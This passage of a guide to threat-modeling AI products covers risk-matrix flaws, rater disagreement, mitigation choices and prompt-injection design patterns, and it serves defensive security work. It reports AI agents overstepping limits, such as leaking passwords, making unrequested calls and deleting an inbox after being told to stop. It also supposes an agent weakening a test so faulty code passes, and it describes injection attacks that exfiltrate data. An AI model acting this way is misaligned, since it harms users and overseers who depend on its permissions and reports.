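Other risk matrices have the same problem as OWASP's grid. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed the mathematics of tables that combine frequency and severity. He concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. Suppose risk is probability times impact, and a chart has probability on one axis and impact on the other. Points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because probability must fall as impact rises to keep the product the same. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so these curves cut across them. Wherever two cells with different ratings share a border,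 some points in the lower-rated cell therefore carry more risk than some points in the higher-rated cell.

For a matrix with green, yellow and red cells, this has the following consequences:

- If two risks have the same color, the matrix can't rank them, and a guess will be right half the time.
- If one risk is yellow and the other is red or green, the matrix may rank them the wrong way round.
- If one is red and the other green, the ranking is reliable, but only if the designer has kept red cells from touching green ones and out of the lowest row and column.

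Cox adds two more requirements. A small change in a risk should never move it straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should get the same color as far as a grid allows. Only one coloring of a three-by-three grid meets all the requirements. It has five green cells along the low-probability and low-impact edges, one red cell where probability and impact are both highest, and three yellow cells. If hazards were spread evenly over this grid, only about 12% of pairs would have one hazard in red and one in green.

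A consistent grid also has a drawback for security, because a disastrous threat has to be green if someone judges it unlikely. However, JPT's *Risk management* reports that most of the papers examined had assigned colors inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

The errors are worst when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common, which Eight to Late describes as quite usual. For example, a grid might split both axes at 0.5 and rate a risk medium if it is above 0.5 on one axis and low if it is above 0.5 on neither. A risk with probability 0.65 and impact 0.1 would then be rated medium, and one with probability 0.35 and impact 0.4 would be rated low, even though the second has the higher product of probability and impact (0.14 against 0.065). Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would give better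 decisions.

Some of these objections disappear when a matrix grades impact alone.

| Cox's objection | Does it affect a matrix that grades only impact? |
|---|---|
| A smaller risk can get a higher rating | Much less, because likelihood can't push a mild harm above a severe one |
| Ratings can be worse than random when severe harms are rare | No, because rarity doesn't change the grade |
| Very different risks can share a rating | Yes |
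| Categories can't show where to spend money | Yes |
| Different people can reach opposite ratings | Yes |

The first objection still partly holds because the anchors combine several measures, such as the number of people affected, the money lost and the time to recover. A leak of 10,001 people's hire dates is graded critical and a leak of 9,000 people's bank details is graded high, though many people would consider the second leak worse. A harm that is worse on every measure never gets a lower grade, but when the measures conflict, the order depends on thresholds that somebody chose.

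With four grades for seven rows, some rows must share a grade. A leak affecting 101 people gets the same grade as one affecting 10,000, so each grade needs a number beside it.

A team could replace the grades with estimates of financial loss. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a law firm that did this when it considered using an LLM to draft letters. Experts estimated how often clients might leave after a privacy failure and how much each event would cost, and software simulated 100,000 outcomes. The estimated losses ranged from about 1.2 million Swiss francs on an optimistic view to 2.7 million on a pessimistic one. A range like this is more informative than a grade of "critical", but the researchers acknowledge that there isn't enough data on AI risks to show whether the estimates are right.

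### How far raters agree

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score short descriptions of real flaws. Each person scored four of the eight descriptions. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and most found the descriptions clear.

Participants still disagreed about basic questions. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said that the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. In another case, an attacker plants code on a website that runs when someone visits the page. Under CVSS guidance, the visit counts as an action by the victim, but only 58% of participants counted it. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether a flaw affects anything beyond the faulty component, opinion split about 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers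 examined. One participant said that asking ten people gets you "10 coin tosses".

People also disagreed with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones. By the study's figures, 51 of the 118 repeated severity labels changed (43%), and 68% of participants changed at least one. Of the changed labels, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, which suggests that people were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient than before.

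Some participants may have decided on the label before working out the score. One wrote that they had chosen "physical" access for a minor weakness to force the score down to low. The same could happen in a threat matrix if a manager who wants a feature finds a reason to call its worst case medium.

These results don't measure how well teams agree on impact. Wunder and colleagues concentrated on three questions about how an attack works, because the impact scores depended too much on facts missing from the descriptions. Participants complained about missing context 67 times for impact, but only 20 times for the three chosen questions combined. A product profile supplies much of this context, including which data is at stake and how many people it concerns. Graders with a profile would plausibly agree more often, but this study can't show that.

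### Threats that nobody lists

If nobody thinks of a threat, the matrix has no row for it, which makes the omission harder to correct than an inconsistent grade. It is also difficult to measure how often this happens, because no one has a complete list of threats to compare the matrix against.

STRIDE, the older checklist of six kinds of attack, may not solve this problem for AI products. Shostack + Friends suggests that it may be too general to find LLM-specific threats any better than brainstorming about LLMs would. Tests of STRIDE on AI systems have also been small. Von der Assen and colleagues report that one research team applied it by hand to a single artificial case, and another adapted it to machine learning and evaluated the result on one use case, without involving users. Neither test can show what proportion of threats an ordinary product team would miss.

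Von der Assen and colleagues tested a tool called ThreatFinderAI with seven people who had no cybersecurity knowledge. The tool reads a diagram of a system and suggests threats to each part, and the user chooses the relevant ones. Four experts, two in cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science, first modeled the threats to a real platform for sharing and analyzing clinical data and found 44. The seven participants, who had watched a video tutorial and received a description of the platform, then used the tool to try to re-create the experts' model.

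The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. These four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the parts of the system. The other three were another software graduate, an information systems graduate and a lawyer. The seven gave the tool scores from 45 to 85 on a standard usability scale of 0 to 100.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. Participants only had to recognize them. Someone who accepted the whole catalogue would have missed none of the experts' threats, though more than half of their list would have been threats that the experts hadn't identified. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats participants chose, or how many relevant ones the other three missed. The experiment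 also had no group working without the tool. And because the experts' model was the standard, the experiment couldn't reveal threats that the experts had overlooked.

The result supports using a fixed list of rows, since recognizing a threat on a list is easier than thinking of it. It also shows the limit of any list. The seven rows will prompt a team to consider poisoned documents, but not attackers who take over its model server and use it to plan break-ins elsewhere. The team should therefore first ask what else could go wrong, without the list, and then compare its answers with the seven rows.

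### Harm without an attacker

The matrix covers only harm that somebody intends, but AI agents can cause similar harm while trying to do what their users asked.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported such a case in November. An AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, and leaked live passwords. The assistant later said it had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions and leaked production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system.

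Other leaks have affected many organizations at once. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the leak affected more than 300 organizations and that the images included billing records. *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how Claude Code saved the commands developers had approved, including any passwords in them, to a file that developers then published with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords and keys in 1,994 public projects.

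A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, reports that an agent read and printed the secret tokens for the user's Telegram bots, and also used them to try to send messages to several chats. This is one person's account, and nobody has confirmed it.

An agent could also fake success. At the small studio with the gardening app, for example, it might weaken a test so that faulty code passed, and the fault could then reach 6,000 phones without any attacker.

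A matrix might have flagged some of these leaks anyway. If the studio's profile listed the file of approved commands as stored data, the data exfiltration row would apply, because outsiders can read a public project. The grades also remain useful for accidents, because an agent that makes a mistake still can't open files or call tools beyond its permissions. The worst case under an attacker is therefore also an upper limit for accidents with the same data and tools.

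The relevance tests cause more trouble because they can leave a serious harm ungraded. Suppose a payroll office plans an agent that reads requests from two trusted clerks and can delete records. No outsider can influence the model, so under the tests the team correctly marks tool abuse "does not apply" and never grades it. But the agent could still misread a request and delete a year of pay records.

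Some harms don't involve a leak or a tool. The hotel group's CV screener might score older applicants lower because of patterns in the model's training data. Every part of the software would work as designed, and the group might not notice until a rejected applicant complained.

Adding rows for accidents to the threat matrix would be convenient, because the team is already meeting with the profile open and one table is easier to keep track of than two, but accidents need a different kind of assessment from attacks. A patient attacker looks for the worst thing the design allows, so the worst case is a sensible basis for the grade. An accident could be anything from trivial to disastrous, so its frequency matters much more. A chatbot that gives one passenger the wrong sailing time is a nuisance, but the ferry company has a serious problem if that happens to every tenth passenger. Questions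 about unfair scoring also call for people who understand employment law and statistics, and a security team may not include them.

The team should therefore split the work between the threat matrix and a separate safety review. For data exfiltration and tool abuse, the team should ask whether the same harm could happen by mistake, even if no attacker can influence the model. If it could, the team adds a row marked "accident" to the matrix and grades it from the same permissions. The safety review should cover wrong, unfair or harmful results in normal use and estimate how often they will occur. A small company can do both in one afternoon if it keeps two lists. The main danger is that nobody does the safety review, so the matrix should name the person responsible for it.

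### Making the grades more consistent

Written anchors are the best-supported remedy for unreliable scores. In the CVSS study, people who said they consulted the official documents while scoring matched the official answers more often. Years of experience and self-rated knowledge of the documents made no difference. Training courses had no measurable effect, though very few participants had taken one. The link between consulting the documents and scoring well is only a correlation, and careful people may do both. All the personal factors together explained 12% of the variation in scores. Still, providing anchors takes little effort. About 30% of participants had never read the official documents, which spread their guidance over three files, so a team should print its anchors on the same page as the matrix.

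The anchors should describe things that people can count or check. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman describes a crewed spaceflight program that defines five levels for each axis in specific engineering terms, with separate definitions for each class of risk, such as the propulsion system. They should also include rulings on difficult cases. For example, a team might decide that a leak of hire dates counts as exposing people's movements, and apply that ruling to every later product.

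When two people grade independently, they can find disagreements before these cause damage. None of the studies above tested whether this improves threat matrices, but Wunder and colleagues used it for the similar task of sorting 311 written comments into categories. Two researchers each sorted the same 40 comments, discussed the differences and rewrote the category definitions. They then sorted all the comments separately and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Rewriting the definitions is the useful step for a matrix because it prevents the same disagreement from recurring.

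The graders have to write down their answers before they talk, since otherwise the more senior person's view may prevail. If they disagree, they should look for the fact that explains the difference. For example, one grader of the bicycle company's lookup might have counted 60 future bookings and the other 40,000 past customers, and they can check the profile to see which is right. If the profile doesn't show this, the higher grade should stand until someone finds out.

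A company with many products can also measure agreement. Raw percentages are misleading because two people who often choose "medium" will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Wunder and colleagues used for the comments, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 70 of 100 rows, and each grades 20% of the rows low, 50% medium, 20% high and 10% critical. They would agree by chance on 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 34% of rows. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66, or about 0.55, which is moderate agreement. A single matrix has too few rows for this calculation, so a team with one product should discuss each difference instead. High agreement doesn't prove the grades are right, because both graders may have relied on the same mistaken profile.

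Recording the reasons for a grade lets others find out why it was given, though it doesn't make people agree. Cox recommends using risk matrices only with careful explanations of the judgments in them. Moia and colleagues published the score for every factor, so a reader can see that theft of user data was labelled high partly because of the attacker's anonymity, and can question that choice. In a threat matrix, the reason should include the number behind the grade and the limit that keeps it from being higher, such as "60 bookings, because the tool can't change past ones".

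Later test results are the only check of the judgements against the real product, and they are easy to misread. Shostack + Friends points out that priorities are tricky to evaluate afterwards, because a team's defenses may prevent the problems it ranked highest. If nobody steals the bicycle company's customer data, the critical grade may have been wrong, or the limit on the lookup may have worked.

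Tests are more informative when they target the facts behind a grade. Testers can use a copy of the product with invented data, take the model's place, and call each tool directly to see what the surrounding software allows. If they can change past bookings as well as future ones, the medium grade for tool abuse was too low. If they fail, the grade may still be too low, because a better tester might succeed. After each round of tests, the team should count the grades that proved too low and note which reasons were false. If most errors come from one question in the profile, such as where output appears, the team should ask that question more carefully for its next product.

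## Turning the matrix into design decisions and keeping it current

For each row that applies, a team can remove one of the threat's preconditions, cap the damage, add a control that makes the attack less likely, transfer part of the loss to someone else, accept the risk, or drop the feature. The table compares these six options for the engineering firm's document search, where a stranger's email could lead the assistant to leak administrators' passwords from staff mailboxes.

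| Option | What the firm would do | Grade for data exfiltration | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a precondition | Leave mailboxes out of the search | Medium | No answers from email |
| Cap the damage | Search only the last 90 days of mail | Critical: one recent password is enough | No answers from older email |
| Add a control | Scan incoming mail for injected instructions | Critical, but an attack is less likely | The scanner hides some genuine mail |
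| Transfer the risk | Buy insurance | Critical, but the insurer pays part of the firm's loss | The premium |
| Accept the risk | Have a director sign for it | Critical | None until an attack |
| Drop the feature | Keep the old keyword search | Not graded | No written answers |

Removing a precondition is the strongest option that still leaves the firm with a product. It works however skilled the attacker is and however often they try, and nobody has to monitor or update it. It can also improve several rows of the matrix at once. For example, if the product can't read mailboxes, strangers can't plant false answers by email either. The change is easiest before launch, when staff don't yet rely on answers from their email.

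Removing a feature makes a product less useful, but that loss can be small compared with the effort of adding a control. The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* estimates the effort of fixes for a fictional grant service, where an attacker might redirect a payment by changing the recipient's bank details. Checking that every account belongs to the right organization would take several months. Removing the self-service page for changing bank details would take several days, but applicants would then have to contact support, and staff might make some changes late or incorrectly. Sometimes nobody loses anything because the product doesn't need the feature. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to manage the risk from such unneeded functions, for example image input in a text-only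 product.

Caps work best for harms that add up gradually, such as refunds. Transferring a risk changes who pays, but people whose data leaked are still exposed, so the grade stays the same. Accepting a risk is sensible for rows graded low and many graded medium. The person who accepts it should have authority over the possible loss, and should record the reason and a review date. If every useful version of a feature still has a critical row that nobody with this authority will accept, the team should drop the feature.

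### Redesigning the email and browser assistant

The travel agency's assistant reads and sends mail for eight employees and works in browsers that are signed in to the bank, booking sites and shared files. Data exfiltration and tool abuse are both critical. Injected text can steal data only if the assistant combines attacker influence, private data and an outbound channel (the lethal trifecta), so the agency can try removing one of the three. Removing any one takes several changes, because the mailbox and the browser each provide all three.

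To measure what each version loses, suppose the agency lists 100 typical tasks: sorting and summarizing mail (40), researching trips on the web (25), replying to messages (15), writing new messages (10) and making bookings (10).

| | As planned | No outsiders' text | No private data | No outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Critical | High | High | Critical |
| Tool abuse | Critical | – | Medium | – |
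| Harmful or false output | High | – | High | High |
| Manipulated decision | Medium | – | – | Medium |
| Poisoned stored data | Medium | – | – | Medium |
| Tasks it can still do | 100 | 10 | 25 | 40 |

A dash means the threat does not apply, and the two missing rows stay at medium or below. These grades cover only attacks by outsiders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar assistant and points out that its user has nothing to gain by attacking it, because it has only the access the user already has.

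If the assistant received no text from outsiders, it could only write new messages from an employee's typed request and staff-maintained templates. The request box would have to block pasted text, since an employee might paste in a customer's email that contains a hidden instruction. These changes would remove four of the five threats, leaving data exfiltration, because the model's supplier would still process customers' names and travel dates.

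Without private data, the assistant would have no mailbox, notes or browsing history, and would research trips in a browser that isn't signed in to anything. A hostile web page could get it to send bogus inquiries to hotels, which staff could sort out in days, or to report a false ferry time that strands a tour group. Employees would probably mention customers in their questions, so someone's travel plans could still leak.

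Removing the outbound channel helps less than the agency might expect. The assistant would sort mail and show summaries in plain text, with no browser and no way to send anything. It couldn't draft replies either, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain, injected text could hide private data in a draft as invisible characters, which the employee would then send. But password-reset emails would still go to the supplier with the rest of the mail, and an intruder at the supplier could use them. The agency can solve this by registering its accounts under a separate address that the assistant can't read, which lowers the grade to high.

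The agency could then build two assistants, one that reads mail but can't send anything and one that searches the web but has no private data. Together they would handle 65 of the 100 tasks, with no grade above high. They must not share memory or pass text to each other. Employees would write messages and make bookings themselves. The agency should also have its booking system alert staff directly to flight changes, so that 200 customers don't miss their trip because a summary left something out.

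### Asking a person to approve each action

Human approval would let the agency keep all 100 tasks, but an employee would have to confirm every action before the assistant took it. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a fairly light burden on a desktop computer, because users expect the actions they asked for, but a much heavier one over a voice interface. They warn against exempting messages to the user's coworkers, since an attacker could make the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

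The agency would also need approval for opening web pages, because a web address can carry data out. If each research task opened 20 pages, the 25 research tasks alone would require 500 approvals.

People who approve many requests miss most of the bad ones, according to an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. But real users also approve 97% of prompts. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they examine a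 few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

The content of the permission prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. An injected note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and nothing about that request looks wrong. In the study, 80 volunteers judged such requests, half of which were unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

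| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

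The gap between the last two prompts could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each. The volunteers also knew their job was to review requests, so busy employees would probably do worse. Even with the best prompt, an attacker who got five unsafe requests to an employee would have a 75% chance of getting at least one approved, if each decision were independent.

Fewer permission prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Another group set its own rules in advance and saw fewer prompts. This group mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67% of the excessive actions it was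 asked about. The two groups didn't see exactly the same prompts, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but the second group also blocked fewer excessive actions overall.

Employees concentrating on their work may not notice an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with deliberately compromised agents. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases with a single warning at the start, 20% with a constant reminder, and 25% with an alert that interrupted them.

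Approval therefore shouldn't lower either of the agency's critical grades, though it makes some attacks less likely. It is most useful for rare and important actions, such as paying a new supplier, where a second employee has time to check. An automated check may work better for routine actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, but an attacker who can keep trying may get past it too.

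Making actions reversible can lower a grade. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an agent's action. The agency could keep deleted files for 30 days in a folder the assistant can't empty, so staff could restore them even if someone had approved the deletion.

### Design patterns that limit injected text

The two-assistant design gives up 35 tasks, and stricter ways of building an agent could restore some of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

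In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a fixed set of actions before it reads anything untrusted. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to tell Friday's tour group the new departure time from the airline's latest email.

1. The model sees only the employee's request and writes a plan: open the airline's email, write a notice, send it to Friday's group.
2. Ordinary software locks the plan and takes the group's addresses from the booking system.
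3. The model reads the airline's email and writes the notice.
4. The software sends the notice and refuses any action that isn't in the plan.

An instruction hidden in the email can't make the assistant open the bank's website or write to anyone else. It can still change the notice, for example by adding a fraudster's phone number, so the rating for false output stays high. The pattern also doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

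Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

1. The privileged model asks for the flight number from the email.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts the number.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer has the format of a flight number and stores it under a label.
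4. The privileged model asks for the status of the flight with that label. The software inserts the real number, which the privileged model never sees.

The worst a hostile email can do here is supply the wrong flight number. The protection is weaker when the quarantined model writes free text, such as a reply, because an attacker can control the wording and include any private data the model received. That model should get only the message it is answering, not the whole mailbox. The drawback is that the privileged model doesn't receive the email's text, so it can't act on anything else the email says, such as that the customer has canceled the trip.

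In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call examines each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Software or another model then combines the answers. When an agent collects invoices this way, a hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats other files. The hotel group's CV screener already works much like this, since each run reads one CV and returns a number. But an applicant can still inflate their own score, so the pattern doesn't protect against manipulated decisions.

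These restrictions can lower a grade because ordinary software enforces them. The evidence for them is mainly logical reasoning by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work through ten example applications. A team therefore still has to test whether its own software enforces the restrictions.

### Requirements, tests and owners

A decision such as "remove the outbound channel" doesn't protect anything until someone carries it out. For each decision, the team should record a requirement, a test designed to break it, and the name of the person responsible. The table does this for the agency's two assistants, with job titles in place of names.

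| Threat | Requirement | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | The mail assistant's account can't send mail or open web pages | Try both directly from that account, without the model | Developer |
| Data exfiltration | Password resets go to an address the assistant can't read | Request a reset, then look for it from the assistant's account | Office manager |
| Tool abuse | The web assistant's browser has no saved logins | Open the bank and each booking site; all must ask for a password | IT contractor |
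| Harmful or false output | The booking system sends flight changes directly to staff | Change a test booking with the assistant switched off | Head of bookings |

Some requirements are worth restating as "never do" limits. Microsoft recommends setting these early because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Every employee can understand a limit like "The mail assistant never sends anything," and a later developer can't mistake it for a preference.

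The limit has to be in software or permissions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. Anthropic's coding agent has "hard deny" rules for actions that its automated check should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. These rules are stronger than an instruction to the model, but the check still has to recognize the action. An account without permission to send mail can't send it, whether or not a check recognizes the attempt.

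If the control is a person, the team needs to test the person's part too. ETSI requires organizations to have, verify and maintain technical measures that make human oversight effective. A team could occasionally mix a harmless but clearly wrong request in with the real ones and count how often approvers stop it.

### Dividing the work with a model supplier

Recording who is responsible for each component, as OWASP advises, still leaves some tasks that need both companies. For the agency's hosted model, the division might look like this:

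| Task | Supplier | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Protect prompts | Secures its systems and reports break-ins by an agreed deadline | Sends only the data that each task needs |
| Change the model | Gives notice and keeps the old version available for a while | Repeats its tests before switching |
| Handle known weaknesses | Describes those it can't fix | Designs around them and warns staff |
| Set permissions and displays | Nothing | Everything |

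Much of this follows ETSI's standard, which requires a company to check an outside provider before using it and to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. Developers must tell the companies that operate the system about threats they can't resolve, and those companies must tell their users.

A supplier's good test results don't show that the agency's own software is secure. OWASP warns that security conclusions about a model don't automatically apply to the software around it, and that results depend on the model version and configuration, so the agency should record both with every result. The agency is probably too small to negotiate a contract with a large supplier, but it can compare suppliers' standard terms and send less data.

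### When to reopen the matrix

A matrix describes one design, so the team should reopen it whenever an answer in the product profile changes.

| Change | Rows to check first |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider rights for an existing one | Tool abuse, data exfiltration |
| A new data source | Data exfiltration, poisoned stored data |
| Memory, or sharing memory between users | Poisoned stored data, data exfiltration |
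| A new group of users | Every row that depends on who can supply text |
| A new place where output appears | Data exfiltration, harmful or false output |
| A new model or supplier | Data exfiltration, and every row that relies on test results |

Even a small change can raise a threat's grade. A medical research office might have a voice assistant that can switch the second-floor lights on and off. A visitor could tell it to turn them off, but anyone can turn them back on, so tool abuse is graded low. Then an electrician adds the socket for a sample freezer to the "second floor" device group. The model, prompt and tool haven't changed, but a visitor could now thaw the only tissue samples from a three-year trial. That harm is irreversible, so the grade becomes critical.

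The electrician has probably never heard of the matrix. The office could have avoided the problem by limiting the tool to a fixed list of lamps, or by requiring the matrix's owner to approve changes to the group. Linking reviews to changes that people already have to request is more reliable than expecting everyone to remember a document.

Suppliers can also change settings. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions of its coding agent on several plans. A studio whose matrix relied on a developer approving every command could have lost that control without changing anything itself. Users who had pinned the setting kept it, so a team should pin any supplier setting that a grade depends on.

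### What rules and standards require in late 2026

ETSI's EN 304 223 standard contains the most direct requirements for threat modeling. An organization deciding whether to create an AI system must document the security risks and how it will reduce them. It must then analyze threats to the system, and should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference. It must repeat the process when someone adds or changes a setting that creates a security risk, which would include the electrician's change. ETSI doesn't prescribe a table or a grading scale. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

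The UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security is voluntary. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the European standard builds on this code, so a team that follows the standard has probably covered most of the code.

The EU AI Act's main security provisions for AI products cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment and safety components in some regulated products. A separate provision requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect those models. The European Commission's *Article 15* says that high-risk systems need an appropriate level of cybersecurity, with measures against attacks such as poisoning and breaches of confidentiality, and that these measures must suit the system's risks. Article 15 doesn't mention threat modeling, but a company could hardly show that its measures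 suit the risks without something similar.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to delay the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the necessary standards, which experts are still writing. OWASP has contributed 70 pages to the draft security standard, prEN 18282, so a matrix based on OWASP's guidance is a reasonable start but does not guarantee compliance.

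The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and breaches can lead to fines. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

If the hotel group operates in the EU, its CV screener would probably count as high-risk. A version it launches before December 2027 falls under these duties only if the group significantly changes the design after that date. If the group later trains the screener on the people it hired, that could be such a change, so it should check its legal position whenever it reopens the matrix.
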